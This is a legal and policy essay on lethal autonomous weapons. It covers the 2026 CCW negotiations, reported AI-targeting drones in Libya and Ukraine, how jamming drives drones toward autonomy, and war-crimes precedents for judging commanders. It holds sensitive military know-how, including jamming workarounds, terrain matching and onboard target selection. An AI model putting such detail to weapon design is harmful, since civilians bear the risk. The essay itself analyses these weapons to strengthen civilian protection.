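According to UNODA (2026), the chair circulated a draft of the final report on 7 July. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes its main provisions. The draft kept the ban on effects that nobody can anticipate and limit, as well as specific measures of control. It also required a weapon's operation to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, four terms absent from the December version. But it no longer restricted the weapons to military objectives by nature. The ICRC asked for that restriction to be restored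 and for a ban on weapons that target people.

Pakistan's delegate made the clearest case for the four terms, recorded in a transcript of 2 September in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The text asked people to determine from a weapon's anticipated effects that its use would be lawful. They can do this only if they can anticipate its behaviour (predictability), and their conclusion is meaningful only if the weapon consistently behaves that way (reliability). After a strike, investigators cannot hold anyone accountable unless they can reconstruct what the system did (traceability) and why (explainability).

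Russia objected that nobody had made clear what the terms meant or how armies would apply them. The objection has some merit, because "predictable" could describe a munition that makes a wrong match once every ten flights or once every thousand. But testers can state that rate for given conditions, so the vagueness was a reason to define the terms. Russia said it was ready to work on definitions.

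The United States objected to the ban on unforeseeable effects itself. Its delegate called the paragraph unclear and said it duplicated the general requirement to comply with the law. The United States could work with the ideas of anticipating and limiting effects, but not with a new prohibition. If the ICRC reads existing law correctly, the ban does largely repeat it. The ban would still have helped commanders, because Article 51 does not say outright that they must be able to anticipate a weapon's effects.

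The draft forbade making civilians the object of an attack "by LAWS". The American delegate replied that weapons are not persons and proposed the more precise "by means of LAWS", which makes clear that a person is carrying out the attack.

### When people must exercise control

The experts also disagreed about when people must exercise control. One proposal would have required people to remain able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. In the United Nations transcript of the debate, Singapore's delegate objected that this implied constant human control, which is impossible in air defence when a threat arrives within seconds. The objection applies well to the Patriot, but not to a munition that searches for hours.

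Singapore also wanted to keep the word "anticipated" in the text, because the law is forward-looking and does not require perfect prediction. Canada suggested changing it to "reasonably anticipated". Both proposals support the less demanding reading of the ICRC's standard, which does not require commanders to foresee freak events.

The chair had changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". Israel welcomed the new order because the old phrase could suggest that someone must control the weapon continuously. In Israel's view, people may also exercise judgement when they design a system, plan a mission and decide to activate the system. The ICRC agreed that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but maintained that people must control its effects in each attack.

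The wording of the measures had also softened. Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" could make essential safeguards optional, while Canada did not regard the measures as existing or cumulative obligations. The ICRC pointed out that "can" requires only that users be able to take the measures listed. A munition with an adjustable timer meets such a rule even if the commander leaves the timer at nine hours.

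The chair's proposal had also dropped the number of engagements. Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC asked for it to be restored. The omission matters little for munitions with one warhead each, because the commander decides how many to launch. But for a weapon that can fire repeatedly, limits on time and area do not determine the number of strikes.

### The last two days

On 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft and explained his changes, according to another United Nations transcript. He had deleted a paragraph that, according to Austria, dealt with manufacturing and other issues. Under the corresponding paragraph in the December version, states were not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that nobody could use lawfully. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it implied a treaty, but the chair feared that "should" would weaken existing duties, so he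 removed the whole paragraph. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted this but did not block the text.

A smaller change affects training more directly. The December text required states to ensure that people understood a weapon's capabilities, limitations and effects. The September draft required only that these "can be understood". The chair explained that understanding itself is difficult to ensure. That is true, but the weaker wording allows an army to write a good manual and never check whether anyone has learned it. Before the Patriot shootdowns, somebody in the US Army understood each part of the problem, but the information did not reach the crews who needed it.

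On 4 September, in a session for which the United Nations has a transcript, the chair also put on record how the group understood its definition of these weapons. The definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A munition with an automatic mode would therefore seem to count even when an operator approves every strike. The definition excludes a system that engages a specific group of targets the attackers have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a category and the system determines which objects to strike, it is included. The definition therefore covers the munition on the supply road.

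The chair then stopped the clock, a diplomatic practice that lets a meeting run past its deadline without changing its official date. The official date is therefore Friday 4 September, but Human Rights Watch says the talks ended in the early hours of 5 September, and AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) also dates the agreement to that Saturday.

### What the adopted report kept and lost

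The chair presented the report to a preparatory committee a few days later, and several states commented on it there. Their statements are in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Together with Human Rights Watch's account, they show how the main provisions fared:

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Drafts and proposals, July to September 2026 | Adopted report |
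|---|---|---|---|
| Effects nobody can anticipate and limit | Use forbidden | Ban still there in July; the United States objects | Restrictions on systems that cannot comply with the law of war |
| Limits on use | Target types, duration, area, number of engagements; military objects only | Number of engagements and "military objectives by nature" dropped | Some measures of control, with gaps in the practical guidance, according to Panama |
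| Changes the weapon makes to its own mission | None that are significant without human intervention | A paragraph on mission parameters still there on the last afternoon | No such limit, according to France |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | Not mentioned | Required in July | Removed, according to Human Rights Watch |
| Understanding the weapon | Capabilities, limitations and effects "are understood" | "Can be understood" from 3 September | Use and anticipated effects "can be understood", according to the chair |

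The December ban on unforeseeable effects can't be quoted as agreed wording. The chair told the committee that the report contained prohibitions, but neither he nor Human Rights Watch mentioned this ban specifically. France, Panama and Human Rights Watch did not name training among the losses, which suggests that it survived in some form but doesn't show how strong the final wording is.

According to Human Rights Watch, the final version also dropped references to ethical considerations and to design and development. It narrowed the applicable law from all international law to the law of war, although the chair described that law slightly more broadly, as international law applicable in armed conflict. Human Rights Watch says Russia, the United States and other states weakened the text by insisting on changes to widely supported provisions.

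Two of the gaps would directly affect the commander on the supply road. The first is the legal review of modified systems, such as the truck-hunting munition after Monday's software update. France said these reviews still needed work, and the United States agreed that the group had not settled when and how states should review modifications. The second gap concerns weapons that change their own mission. A forecast made at two o'clock for one stretch of road is useless if the munition can move its search elsewhere.

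The loss of the four terms is the most serious. The adopted text requires control and human judgement, and Italy's delegate said that people may exercise them directly or indirectly. A commander could therefore do most of the judging before activation, as the ICRC's standard also allows. But to judge in advance, a commander must know how the weapon will behave, and the text no longer requires states to provide weapons that behave predictably and reliably. A commander may have to judge the effects of a munition on a road with farm traffic when its makers cannot give its error rate in those conditions.

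### How states read the result

Hours before the adoption, Turkey set out the terms on which it would join the consensus. In its view, the references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond the existing law of war and do not require constant direct control. Turkey reads "must" in the text as reflecting duties that each state already has. Turkey, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, said that joining the consensus did not mean it accepted that these passages reflect customary law binding on every state. It also opposes using the group's work as a basis for a binding instrument.

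Russia welcomed the report but told the preparatory committee that it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions or prohibitions. It accepted that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, and added that states should decide on the specific forms and methods themselves. States need some freedom, since a ship's defensive gun and a radar-hunting munition call for different controls. But the degree of freedom Russia wants would let one army require a recall link and another regard a launch order as sufficient, with both claiming to follow the same text.

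Austria thought the result fell well below its expectations. Its delegate regretted the loss of important paragraphs and said a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute to a text developed over three years. Austria still considered the agreed elements a solid basis for negotiating a protocol, and argued that another round of discussion alone would not resolve the remaining disputes. Human Rights Watch similarly called the report significantly watered down but sufficient for negotiations to begin.

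The ICRC had said the same of the July draft and urged states to preserve that text as a baseline. The provisions it called essential included the paragraph on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, which the final version left out. The United States praised the explanation of control and human judgement as a critical advance, and asked for several more years of expert work on how existing rules apply.

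The subtitle of *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the legal blog EJIL:Talk!, is "Consensus Without Agreement?", which describes these statements fairly well. States accepted the same words but disagreed about whether those words should lead to new law.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The group had left the next step to the CCW's Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes two plans before the states. Seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador chairing the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end.

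Support for binding rules had grown quickly. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, including 70 of the 128 CCW members, a majority. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' own count had reached 98 (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). On 18 November, the ICRC warned states in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act at once to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

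Under the consensus rule, a majority was not enough. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reported that states had agreed to further talks, with 2028 as the target, without settling whether any resulting measures would be legally binding. It attributed the weaker agreement to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributed the lack of a treaty mandate to American and Russian opposition. The talks may therefore end in a protocol, which would bind the states that join it, or in a set of recommendations.

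### What binds a commander now

A commander who activates a loitering munition in December 2026 has no new international rule to obey. Portugal's delegate reminded colleagues on 3 September that the experts were not negotiating a treaty or codifying law. The report alone does not oblige a commander to set a time limit or attend a course, but an army can copy its wording into its own orders, which its officers must then follow.

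The report does not loosen any existing duty either. Panama stated for the record that no one may interpret the report's elements in a way that conflicts with the ban on indiscriminate attacks. Additional Protocol I and customary law still apply, so a commander who has no idea what else on the road could trigger the munition may already be breaking the law, regardless of what happened to the ban in the December draft.

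No treaty sets a maximum search time or area for such a munition, so the commander still has to work out these limits from the traffic, the weapon's error rates and the age of the reconnaissance.

Additional Protocol I also does not mention training in how a particular weapon behaves. It implies the need for such training, because taking all feasible precautions with a munition requires knowing what makes it strike. The explicit training requirements are national, such as those in the American directive. A commander whose army has none still needs the test results before two o'clock and may have to find out who holds them.

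## Drones that find their own targets in Libya and Ukraine

In 2021, five years before the experts in Geneva adopted their text, another United Nations body, the panel that monitors the arms embargo on Libya, wrote that autonomous weapons had hunted soldiers there (United Nations, 2021). The panel was describing an offensive in spring 2020, in which the Turkish-backed government in Tripoli drove back the forces of Khalifa Haftar. The weapons it named included the Kargu-2, a small loitering munition made by the Turkish company STM.

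### What the panel wrote about the Kargu-2

In paragraph 63 of its report, the panel wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down supply convoys and retreating troops. It said the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

This passage does not establish that a machine chose to kill someone, though people often cite it as the first known case. The panel does not identify any particular strike by a Kargu-2, or give a place, date or victim. Because of the word "or", piloted drones could have made every attack it describes. A munition that can attack without a link to an operator may also have had one, with the operator watching. The panel's job was to trace arms deliveries, and it is more specific about those. It lists the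 Kargu-2, identified on 27 May 2020, among Turkish transfers that broke the embargo, so the evidence that the weapon was in Libya is much better than the evidence of how anyone used it.

STM rejected the panel's description. Its chief executive told Nikkei Asia in June 2021 that the Kargu-2 cannot select and attack a target unless an operator presses a button. The company had an interest in denying the panel's claim, but the panel did not publish its evidence, so it is unclear which account is right.

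A retreating convoy would be a difficult target for such a weapon because some of the soldiers may be wounded or trying to surrender, and some of the drivers may be civilians. Without a communications link to the weapon, the commander would have to allow for all of these possibilities before launch.

### Following a target that a person chose

Far more evidence comes from Ukraine, but "AI targeting" there can mean three things. The software may follow an object that a person has picked on the screen. It may look for that object again after losing the radio link or losing sight of it. In the third case, the only one in which the drone is an autonomous weapon, the software may receive just a class of object and an area, and select the target itself.

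The best-documented function is following a target that a person has already chosen. *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* (Litnarovych, 2026) cites a report that Ukrainian drones use machine vision in the last several hundred metres before impact. At an assumed 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. Very little can change around the target in that time, and the person who chose it was looking at it moments before.

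Chivers (2025), reporting for the *New York Times*, describes one such attack. A Ukrainian pilot aimed a Bumblebee drone at a building that Russian soldiers were using, then flicked a switch that released the drone from his control. The drone lost its signal as it descended, but it kept the building in view, corrected its course and exploded against an outside wall. Piloted drones had missed the same building. A second drone filmed the strike, but the footage didn't show whether it had hurt anyone.

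Moving vehicles have been harder for targeting software to follow than buildings. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, published in June 2025, describes footage from January 2024 of a Russian Lancet-3 that locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The error was harmless because the nearest similar shape was rubble. A Ukrainian pilot whose unit tested AI targeting told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and coped badly with a vehicle crossing uneven ground. So even when a person has chosen the target, the commander needs to know what the software does when it loses track of it.

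### Finding the target again without a link

A drone that loses its link far from the target must first find its way there. According to a Ukrainian ministry's account in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026), the drone finds its position without GPS by comparing the roads, rivers and terrain in its camera images with stored satellite pictures. On the final approach, it switches from manual to autonomous control, and its software looks for military equipment in the video.

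The terrain matching works because rivers don't move, but a truck may move after the operator chooses it. The drone then needs a rule for how closely a vehicle must resemble the chosen one. If the rule is loose, the drone will accept a similar truck parked nearby. It has then selected a new target, even though the crew's paperwork still shows that a person chose one.

It is hard to tell from outside whether the American-made Hornet selects its own targets. Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, reports that Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, that the Hornet can fly more than 200 kilometres, and that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. The figures come from an unnamed defence source. Janes' reference work credits the Hornet with "autonomous detection, tracking, and engagement of targets". RSIS (2026),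 a research school in Singapore, writes that such drones home in on their targets "semi-autonomously". Both descriptions could be accurate if the munition has several modes, but neither makes clear whether a person picks the target.

The difference matters more at that range. At an assumed 120 kilometres an hour, a Hornet needs an hour and forty minutes to fly 200 kilometres, and a truck at 60 kilometres an hour can be 100 kilometres away by then. Unless someone keeps watching the truck and can still communicate with the drone, the software will usually have to find any truck instead of the original one. RSIS counts 130 strikes by drones of this kind on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026.

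### Selecting a target from a class

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, an earlier CSIS study, found that Ukrainian systems typically did not find, select and engage targets on their own. Two cases that became public in 2026 are exceptions.

Ukraine carried out the first such attack in 2024, as a one-off test. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), which draws on a *New Scientist* report, ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they met, and two Russian soldiers died. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the source of the account, as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." Kokhanovskyy makes drones and has a commercial interest in the claim.

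That is a forecast of a kind, and it may be accurate on an empty stretch of front, but it makes the attack lawful only if everyone in the area is a combatant who is still fighting. If a wounded man is lying in a trench, the forecast means the drones will kill him. The commander needed to know who was there, and nothing in Kokhanovskyy's account shows that anyone checked for wounded or surrendering people.

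The better documented case is Russian. On 6 July 2026, a small Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing two men and a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that operators had programmed the drone to fly to the station and then choose its exact target, most likely propane tanks, which its software was trained to recognise.

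Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the evidence. The drones carried cameras but no antennas, and about six flew together without transmitting. Each examined drone contained a Jetson Orin, a minicomputer from the American chip company Nvidia that costs a few hundred dollars. The drone from the fatal attack was not encrypted, so Ukrainian experts could examine its terrain pictures and code listing the kinds of target it was trained to attack.

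The missing antennas rule out a remote pilot. The minicomputer is weaker evidence that the drone chose its own target, because the same part could be used for terrain matching alone. Ukrainian intelligence has also found a Jetson in Russia's larger Geran-2 drone, but UNITED24 Media's *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech* reports only a belief that it recognises targets. The Molniya differs in its code, which so far only Ukrainian officials have described. The two wrecks they showed to reporters came from other drones. Still, several independent signs suggest that the Molniya chose its own target. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the think tank CSIS, told Kramer it would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

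The three people died because the drone hit a wall on its way to the tanks. A better recognition system would not have saved them, and neither would a smaller search area, since the operators had already narrowed it to one petrol station. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming these drones at pumps and propane tanks, along with military recruitment offices. An ordinary petrol station is a civilian object unless it is serving the enemy's forces. If this one was not, the attack was already unlawful when someone typed in the destination. A direct hit on a propane tank could have killed more people than the crash did.

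Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, said that Ukrainian forces were testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza notes that nobody has reported deaths from these systems.

### Why jamming pushes drones towards autonomy

An ordinary attack drone sends video to its pilot and receives steering commands by radio. The enemy can jam either signal with radio noise, and the drone then drifts off or crashes. Guidance software on board the drone keeps working despite the jamming. The newsletter Trench Art reports that AI guidance reached short-range drones on a large scale in 2025 and medium-range ones in 2026, and that it has largely solved the jamming problem for Ukrainian crews.

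Breaking Defense (2025) reports a think tank's finding that Ukraine tripled or quadrupled its drones' odds of hitting Russian targets by adding AI models that it had retrained on combat data. That figure does not include hits on unintended targets. A drone that keeps flying where a piloted one would have crashed also has more chances to hit the wrong thing, so a commander should ask how often that happens too.

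Another reason to use autonomous drones is to protect pilots, who have become prime targets, according to Kramer. But drones can also avoid jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable. The Institute for the Study of War found that both armies turned to these drones when AI guidance disappointed them in 2024 and early 2025. Nobody can jam the cable, and the pilot sees the target until the end, but the cable limits the drone's range. When the target is within range, the duty to choose the means that endangers civilians least gives the commander a reason to prefer a cable-guided drone.

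Jamming also tends to remove the operator's control when it is needed most. Jammers are placed near the troops and vehicles they protect, so the link usually fails as the drone approaches them. This is also where vehicles come and go, crews surrender and medics come for the wounded. Even without jamming, a drone may lose the signal when it dives behind houses or trees.

The link's average reliability can therefore overstate how many errors an operator will catch. In an invented example, a unit makes 100 attacks. Sixty are on quiet positions, where the link holds to the end 95 per cent of the time and 2 drones head for the wrong target. Forty are near units on the move, where it holds 30 per cent of the time and 10 drones head for the wrong target. The operator can catch about 5 of the 12 errors, because most of them happen where the link usually fails. Staff who relied on the average, 69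 per cent, might expect the operator to catch 8.

A commander relying on an operator's veto should therefore ask how often the link holds over the last kilometre to that kind of target. Armies that fight under constant jamming know roughly where their drones lose contact, so after a few weeks at the front, a commander can reasonably foresee that a link will be lost.

### The law when the technology fails

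Blank (2025) argues in *The Law of Armed Conflict – in the Dark* that an army's legal duties stay the same when an enemy jams, spoofs or shuts down technology the army depends on, but the means of performing them change. If an attacker normally verifies targets with satellites and drones and loses both, it must still do everything feasible to verify them by other means, although less is feasible with fewer tools.

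Article 57 requires an attacker to cancel an attack when it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military. Once a drone loses its link, the commander has no video to reveal this and no way to cancel, and the law does not require the impossible. But losing the link does not seem to excuse the decision to launch, which the commander made while the link still worked and everyone knew it might not last. Blank asks what happens when the enemy severs the connection to an autonomous system already in use, but leaves the question open. The best answer seems to be that the commander has to judge the launch as if the link will fail, unless there is good reason to think it will hold.

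Her essay is more definite about preparation. She writes that staff should gather information about civilians' movements in advance, for use when nobody can watch them. If the link to the weapon is lost, operators also lose a common precaution called "shift cold", which means steering a missile away from its target in mid-flight because civilians have appeared. A plan that relies on this precaution to keep the expected harm acceptable is then no longer sound.

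### What crews learn, and how fast the software changes

Blank wants armies to train the way they will fight, practising the legal decisions as well as the flying. For technical training, she points to the US Army's artillery school, which has gone back to teaching maps and hand calculation, partly because cyber-attacks in Ukraine had disabled automated systems, and to US naval officers who want crews to practise navigating without GPS. Legal training is harder. She cites Camilla Cooper, who argues that commanders have relied on detailed procedures for estimating civilian harm, instead of making the proportionality judgement themselves, for so long that many cannot make it unaided.

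In an equivalent exercise for drone crews, the instructor would cut the link without warning a few minutes before impact, then ask the commander what the drone might now strike. A commander who can't answer should not have launched it. The exercise would cost almost nothing and would test commanders under the kind of doubt that the Patriot crews' drills left out.

Little is public about what Ukrainian or Russian crews learn, but it is easier to see how fast the software is changing. In early 2024 a Lancet drone was attacking debris, and in mid-2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that the AI revolution had not yet arrived. By September 2026 one type of AI-guided munition was flying about 110 times a day. Anything a crew learned about its drone's weaknesses in 2024 is probably out of date, and some of it may now be dangerously wrong.

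If an update made the Hornet slightly more likely to mistake a bus for a truck and the unit took a week to notice, about 770 munitions would have flown with the fault at 110 launches a day. The same launch rate could also make testing quicker, because about four weeks of launches could supply the 3,000 error-free trials needed to show a rate of wrong strikes below 1 in 1,000.

Those launches count as trials only if someone records what each munition hit. A munition that has lost its link sends back no video before it explodes. Crews can film the strike with a second drone, as the Bumblebee's pilot did, but they are more likely to do this for important targets than for a representative sample. If they leave out flights with no recorded outcome, the error rate will look lower than it is.

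Training data causes a further problem. Ukraine retrains its models on pictures from the front, where there are many military trucks and few school buses. A model can get better at finding the trucks while nobody measures how often it selects a school bus as a target. The Molniya's training may have included even less of real streets, since Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, told Kramer that its makers had trained it in virtual reality. A new version of a model can also perform better on average but worse on some object that the old version handled well.

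Training courses cannot keep up with software that may change between missions. A unit can refuse to load an update unless it comes with a short note on what has changed, which civilian vehicles it was tested on, and what the drone now does when it loses the link to its operator. Courses then need to teach what changes slowly, such as what a camera cannot see and why a match by the software does not establish what the object is.

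Even an attentive operator may have trouble checking the software's choice of target. Kuzakov and Martyshchenko (2026), reporting for Radio Svoboda, quote an enthusiastic description of a system that detects a target from a kilometre away, when the operator may not see it, and draws a small square around it. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers that distance in 36 seconds. If the operator approves the target before they can make out what is in the square, the software has in effect selected it.

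### An ambulance at the treeline

The figures in this case are invented. At 2:00 a commander launches a drone at three armoured carriers that reconnaissance has found in a treeline 30 kilometres away. The drone flies at 100 kilometres an hour and should arrive at 2:18. At 2:12, with 10 kilometres to go, jamming cuts the link. At 2:15 an ambulance drives in to collect soldiers wounded by shelling earlier that afternoon. The law protects the ambulance even though it belongs to the enemy's army.

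The drone's camera can recognise a vehicle only from within a kilometre, so for more than five minutes after the link fails, neither the operator nor the software can see the treeline through it. A second drone overhead may show the operator an ambulance arriving, but the operator cannot send that information to the first drone.

What happens next depends on the drone's settings. The operator cannot have picked a carrier for it to follow, because the link failed 9 kilometres too early. If the drone is searching for a match to a stored picture of one particular carrier, it may select that carrier or something similar. If it may strike any vehicle in the treeline and all four match equally well, the ambulance has a one in four chance of being the target. If two of the carriers have driven off, the chance is one in two.

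Nobody could have predicted an ambulance at 2:15. But the commander knew about the shelling, and ambulances go where people are hurt. The unit knew from earlier flights that jamming near the front was heavy. Armies often carry their wounded in the same armoured vehicles that carry their infantry. Together these facts made a wrong strike of this kind reasonably foreseeable at 2:00, and several limits were available:

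| Limit set before launch | Effect on the ambulance | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| End the search at 2:30 | None, because the strike comes at 2:18 | Very little |
| Search only the treeline | None, because the ambulance is inside it | Very little |
| Strike only tracked armoured vehicles | Protects an ordinary van, but not an armoured ambulance | The drone ignores supply trucks |
| Hold fire on a vehicle with a red cross | Protects it only if the camera can see the cross through mud, nets or darkness | The enemy may paint false crosses |
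| Send no drone that may strike without a link for an hour after shelling | Protects it if the medics come within the hour | The carriers may leave |
| Abort if the link fails before the operator has chosen a vehicle | Protects it | Many flights achieve nothing |

Having the drone abort when it lost its link would have helped most, because that works even if nobody had foreseen the ambulance. The commander would also have to choose a safe place beforehand for the drone to come down.

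The objection is that this gives up the advantage the software was meant to provide. If jamming cuts the link too early in six flights out of ten, only four can end in an attack, and the unit needs an average of two and a half drones per attack. RSIS puts the price of medium-range drones at a few thousand dollars each, so an army may be able to afford that. The failed flights matter more when the carriers are about to join an assault. The commander might then wait for a cable-controlled drone to come within reach, or use artillery with an observer watching the treeline until it fires.

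Some risk remains even with the strictest setting. If the operator chooses a carrier from a kilometre away and the link fails a second later, the drone will fly on for another 35 seconds. An ambulance at 40 kilometres an hour covers almost 400 metres in that time and could pull up beside the carrier just before the explosion. The interval is short enough that a commander with a recent picture of the roads into the treeline can sensibly estimate that risk at 2:00.

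## How a commander would be judged afterwards

If the drone hits the ambulance in the treeline at 2:18, a court may later have to decide what the commander should have foreseen at 2:00. States agree that machines cannot be held accountable, but *Three lessons on the regulation of autonomous weapons systems to ensure accountability* (Boulanin and Bo, 2023) points out that this leaves open how courts would hold people responsible in practice. No international court appears to have tried anyone for a strike by an autonomous weapon, so the closest cases concern a retreating army, artillery fire and crimes committed by soldiers.

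Prosecutors could charge a commander for launching the weapon, or they could rely on command responsibility, which makes superiors criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. The two charges require different kinds of knowledge.

### Rendulic and the burning of Finnmark

In autumn 1944, General Lothar Rendulic's German army was retreating from Finland into the Norwegian province of Finnmark. Finland had made peace with the Soviet Union, Soviet troops were pursuing his army, and Germany had just recalled four of his best divisions. Rendulic removed the population and destroyed the province's houses, bridges and ports to leave nothing the Soviet troops could use. They did not follow as far as he had expected.

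An American military tribunal at Nuremberg tried Rendulic in the Hostages trial and gave judgment in February 1948. The law allowed an army to destroy enemy property only if the war urgently required it. According to the text in the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949), the judges accepted that, in retrospect, the destruction may not have been necessary. But they held that they had to judge "the situation as it appeared to the defendant at the time". Rendulic knew that the enemy could advance by land or put troops ashore behind him. He had little information about Soviet plans, and the cold and short days made air reconnaissance almost impossible. The judges decided that he could honestly have thought the destruction necessary, so they acquitted him on this charge.

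The judges may have been generous to Rendulic about the facts. According to an argument against him in the trial papers at Harvard Law School, the Germans were intercepting Soviet radio messages and questioning prisoners. One of his own corps commanders testified that the destruction was plainly unnecessary. In their reasoning on this charge, the judges wrote little about what else he could have found out.

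Elsewhere in the same judgment, the judges were much stricter about missing information. They held that a general in charge of occupied territory must demand fuller reports if those he receives are inadequate, and that one who fails to do so is "in no position to plead his own dereliction as a defence". The two rulings distinguish a commander who cannot get information from one who does not ask for it. If low cloud grounded the only surveillance drone over the supply road, the commander would be unable to get information, as in the Arctic darkness, but could not say the same about a test report left unread.

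Both rulings have limits as precedents. The Finnmark charge was about property, and the judges saw no evidence that the evacuation had directly killed anyone. A court might expect more care before a decision that could kill civilians. The ruling on reports concerned generals whose troops had killed thousands of people in reprisals and whose headquarters had received reports of the killings. The tribunal convicted Rendulic on other charges, and the Jewish Virtual Library gives his sentence as 20 years.

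### Galić and the football match

Stanislav Galić commanded the Bosnian Serb corps around Sarajevo from September 1992 to August 1994. In 2003, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) convicted him over a campaign of shelling and sniping at the city's civilians. The trial judges sentenced him to 20 years in prison, which the appeals judges later raised to life.

To decide whether an attack was proportionate, the majority in the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003) asked what "a reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator" could have expected, making reasonable use of the information available. Like the Hostages judges, the majority excluded hindsight, but an attacker who sincerely expects no civilian deaths still fails its test if the available information clearly pointed to them.

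Failing that test makes an attack unlawful, but a criminal conviction requires more. According to the ICTY's digest of *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), prosecutors must prove that the accused acted wilfully and knew the facts that made excessive civilian harm foreseeable. On this reading, a commander can be convicted only if they knew facts such as how much market traffic was on the road and how often the munition misidentifies trucks. The court then decides what a reasonable person would have expected from those facts.

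One incident in the case closely resembles the problem of the interval. On 1 June 1993, residents of the Dobrinja district held a football tournament in a car park they had chosen because apartment blocks and a hill hid it from the Serb positions. About 200 people were watching when two shells landed, killing more than ten and injuring about 100. The court had no evidence that the Serb forces knew about the match, but the majority still called the attack indiscriminate shelling of a civilian area. Firing into a residential neighbourhood without taking feasible precautions to verify the target was unlawful whether or not a match was under way, so the gunners needed to foresee only that civilians would be in the neighbourhood.

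The judges also considered how a poor view affects an attacker's responsibility. A sniper had killed a woman from about 1,100 metres away as she fetched water from a river. They reasoned that the sniper either had good optics and could have seen that she was a civilian, or lacked them and was reckless to disregard that possibility. A commander who knows that a munition's camera cannot distinguish a grain truck from an army truck faces a similar difficulty, although the sniper had picked out one person and the commander has not.

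Neither Rendulic nor Galić used an autonomous weapon, so applying their cases to one requires caution. Galić's conviction also rested on a pattern of attacks over nearly two years. His lawyers blamed targeting errors and stray bullets, but according to the ICTY's summary, the indictment did not cover legitimate attacks that killed civilians unintentionally. The judgment is therefore a better guide to how a court would treat a commander who fires without looking than one who makes a single mistaken strike after a careful search.

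### The mental element in a charge of launching

A commander can break the rules on precautions without committing a war crime, because the crime also requires a guilty state of mind. The main dispute is whether recklessness is enough. A reckless commander realises that farmers may be on the road, accepts that risk and launches anyway, whereas a negligent one never thinks about farmers, although a competent commander would have.

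Under Article 85 of Additional Protocol I, "wilfully" making civilians the object of attack is a grave breach, one of the most serious violations, if it causes death or serious injury. The Galić judges held that "wilfully" includes recklessness but not ordinary negligence. They also held that indiscriminate attacks may count as attacks on civilians, so a commander could not escape the charge just by saying that the munition was meant for army trucks. The judgment isn't entirely consistent, because the judges also wrote that an attacker must have been aware, or "should have been aware", that the victims were civilians, which sounds like negligence. The tribunal's digest leaves out the words "should have been aware".

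The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that established the International Criminal Court (ICC), requires prosecutors to prove more. Unless another rule applies, Article 30 requires intent and knowledge. For the consequences of an act, the accused need only have known that they would occur in the ordinary course of events. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) reports that ICC judges have interpreted this as virtual certainty and have excluded recklessness.

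*The Combatant's Stance* (Ohlin, 2016) treats the question as unsettled. Lawyers from civil-law countries often regard accepting a known risk as a form of intent, while common-law lawyers usually do not. Some scholars also argue that the exception in Article 30 allows the lower standard for particular war crimes. These arguments are respectable, but the ICC judgments from 2012 and 2014 that Buchan and Tsagourias cite make it unlikely that the court would convict a commander for a launch that was only reckless.

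The difference between knowing of a risk and being virtually certain of the result could decide a case. When 200 civilian and 5 military trucks use the supply road, about 46 per cent of the munition's matches are civilian. A commander who knows this and launches one munition takes a very large risk, but is far from virtually certain that it will hit a civilian truck. If the commander launches ten munitions and each strikes one truck, the chance that at least one truck is civilian is 99.8 per cent (1 − 0.543^10). Someone who approves a whole series of launches may therefore know, in the legal sense, that a civilian truck will be hit, even if someone who launches a single munition does not.

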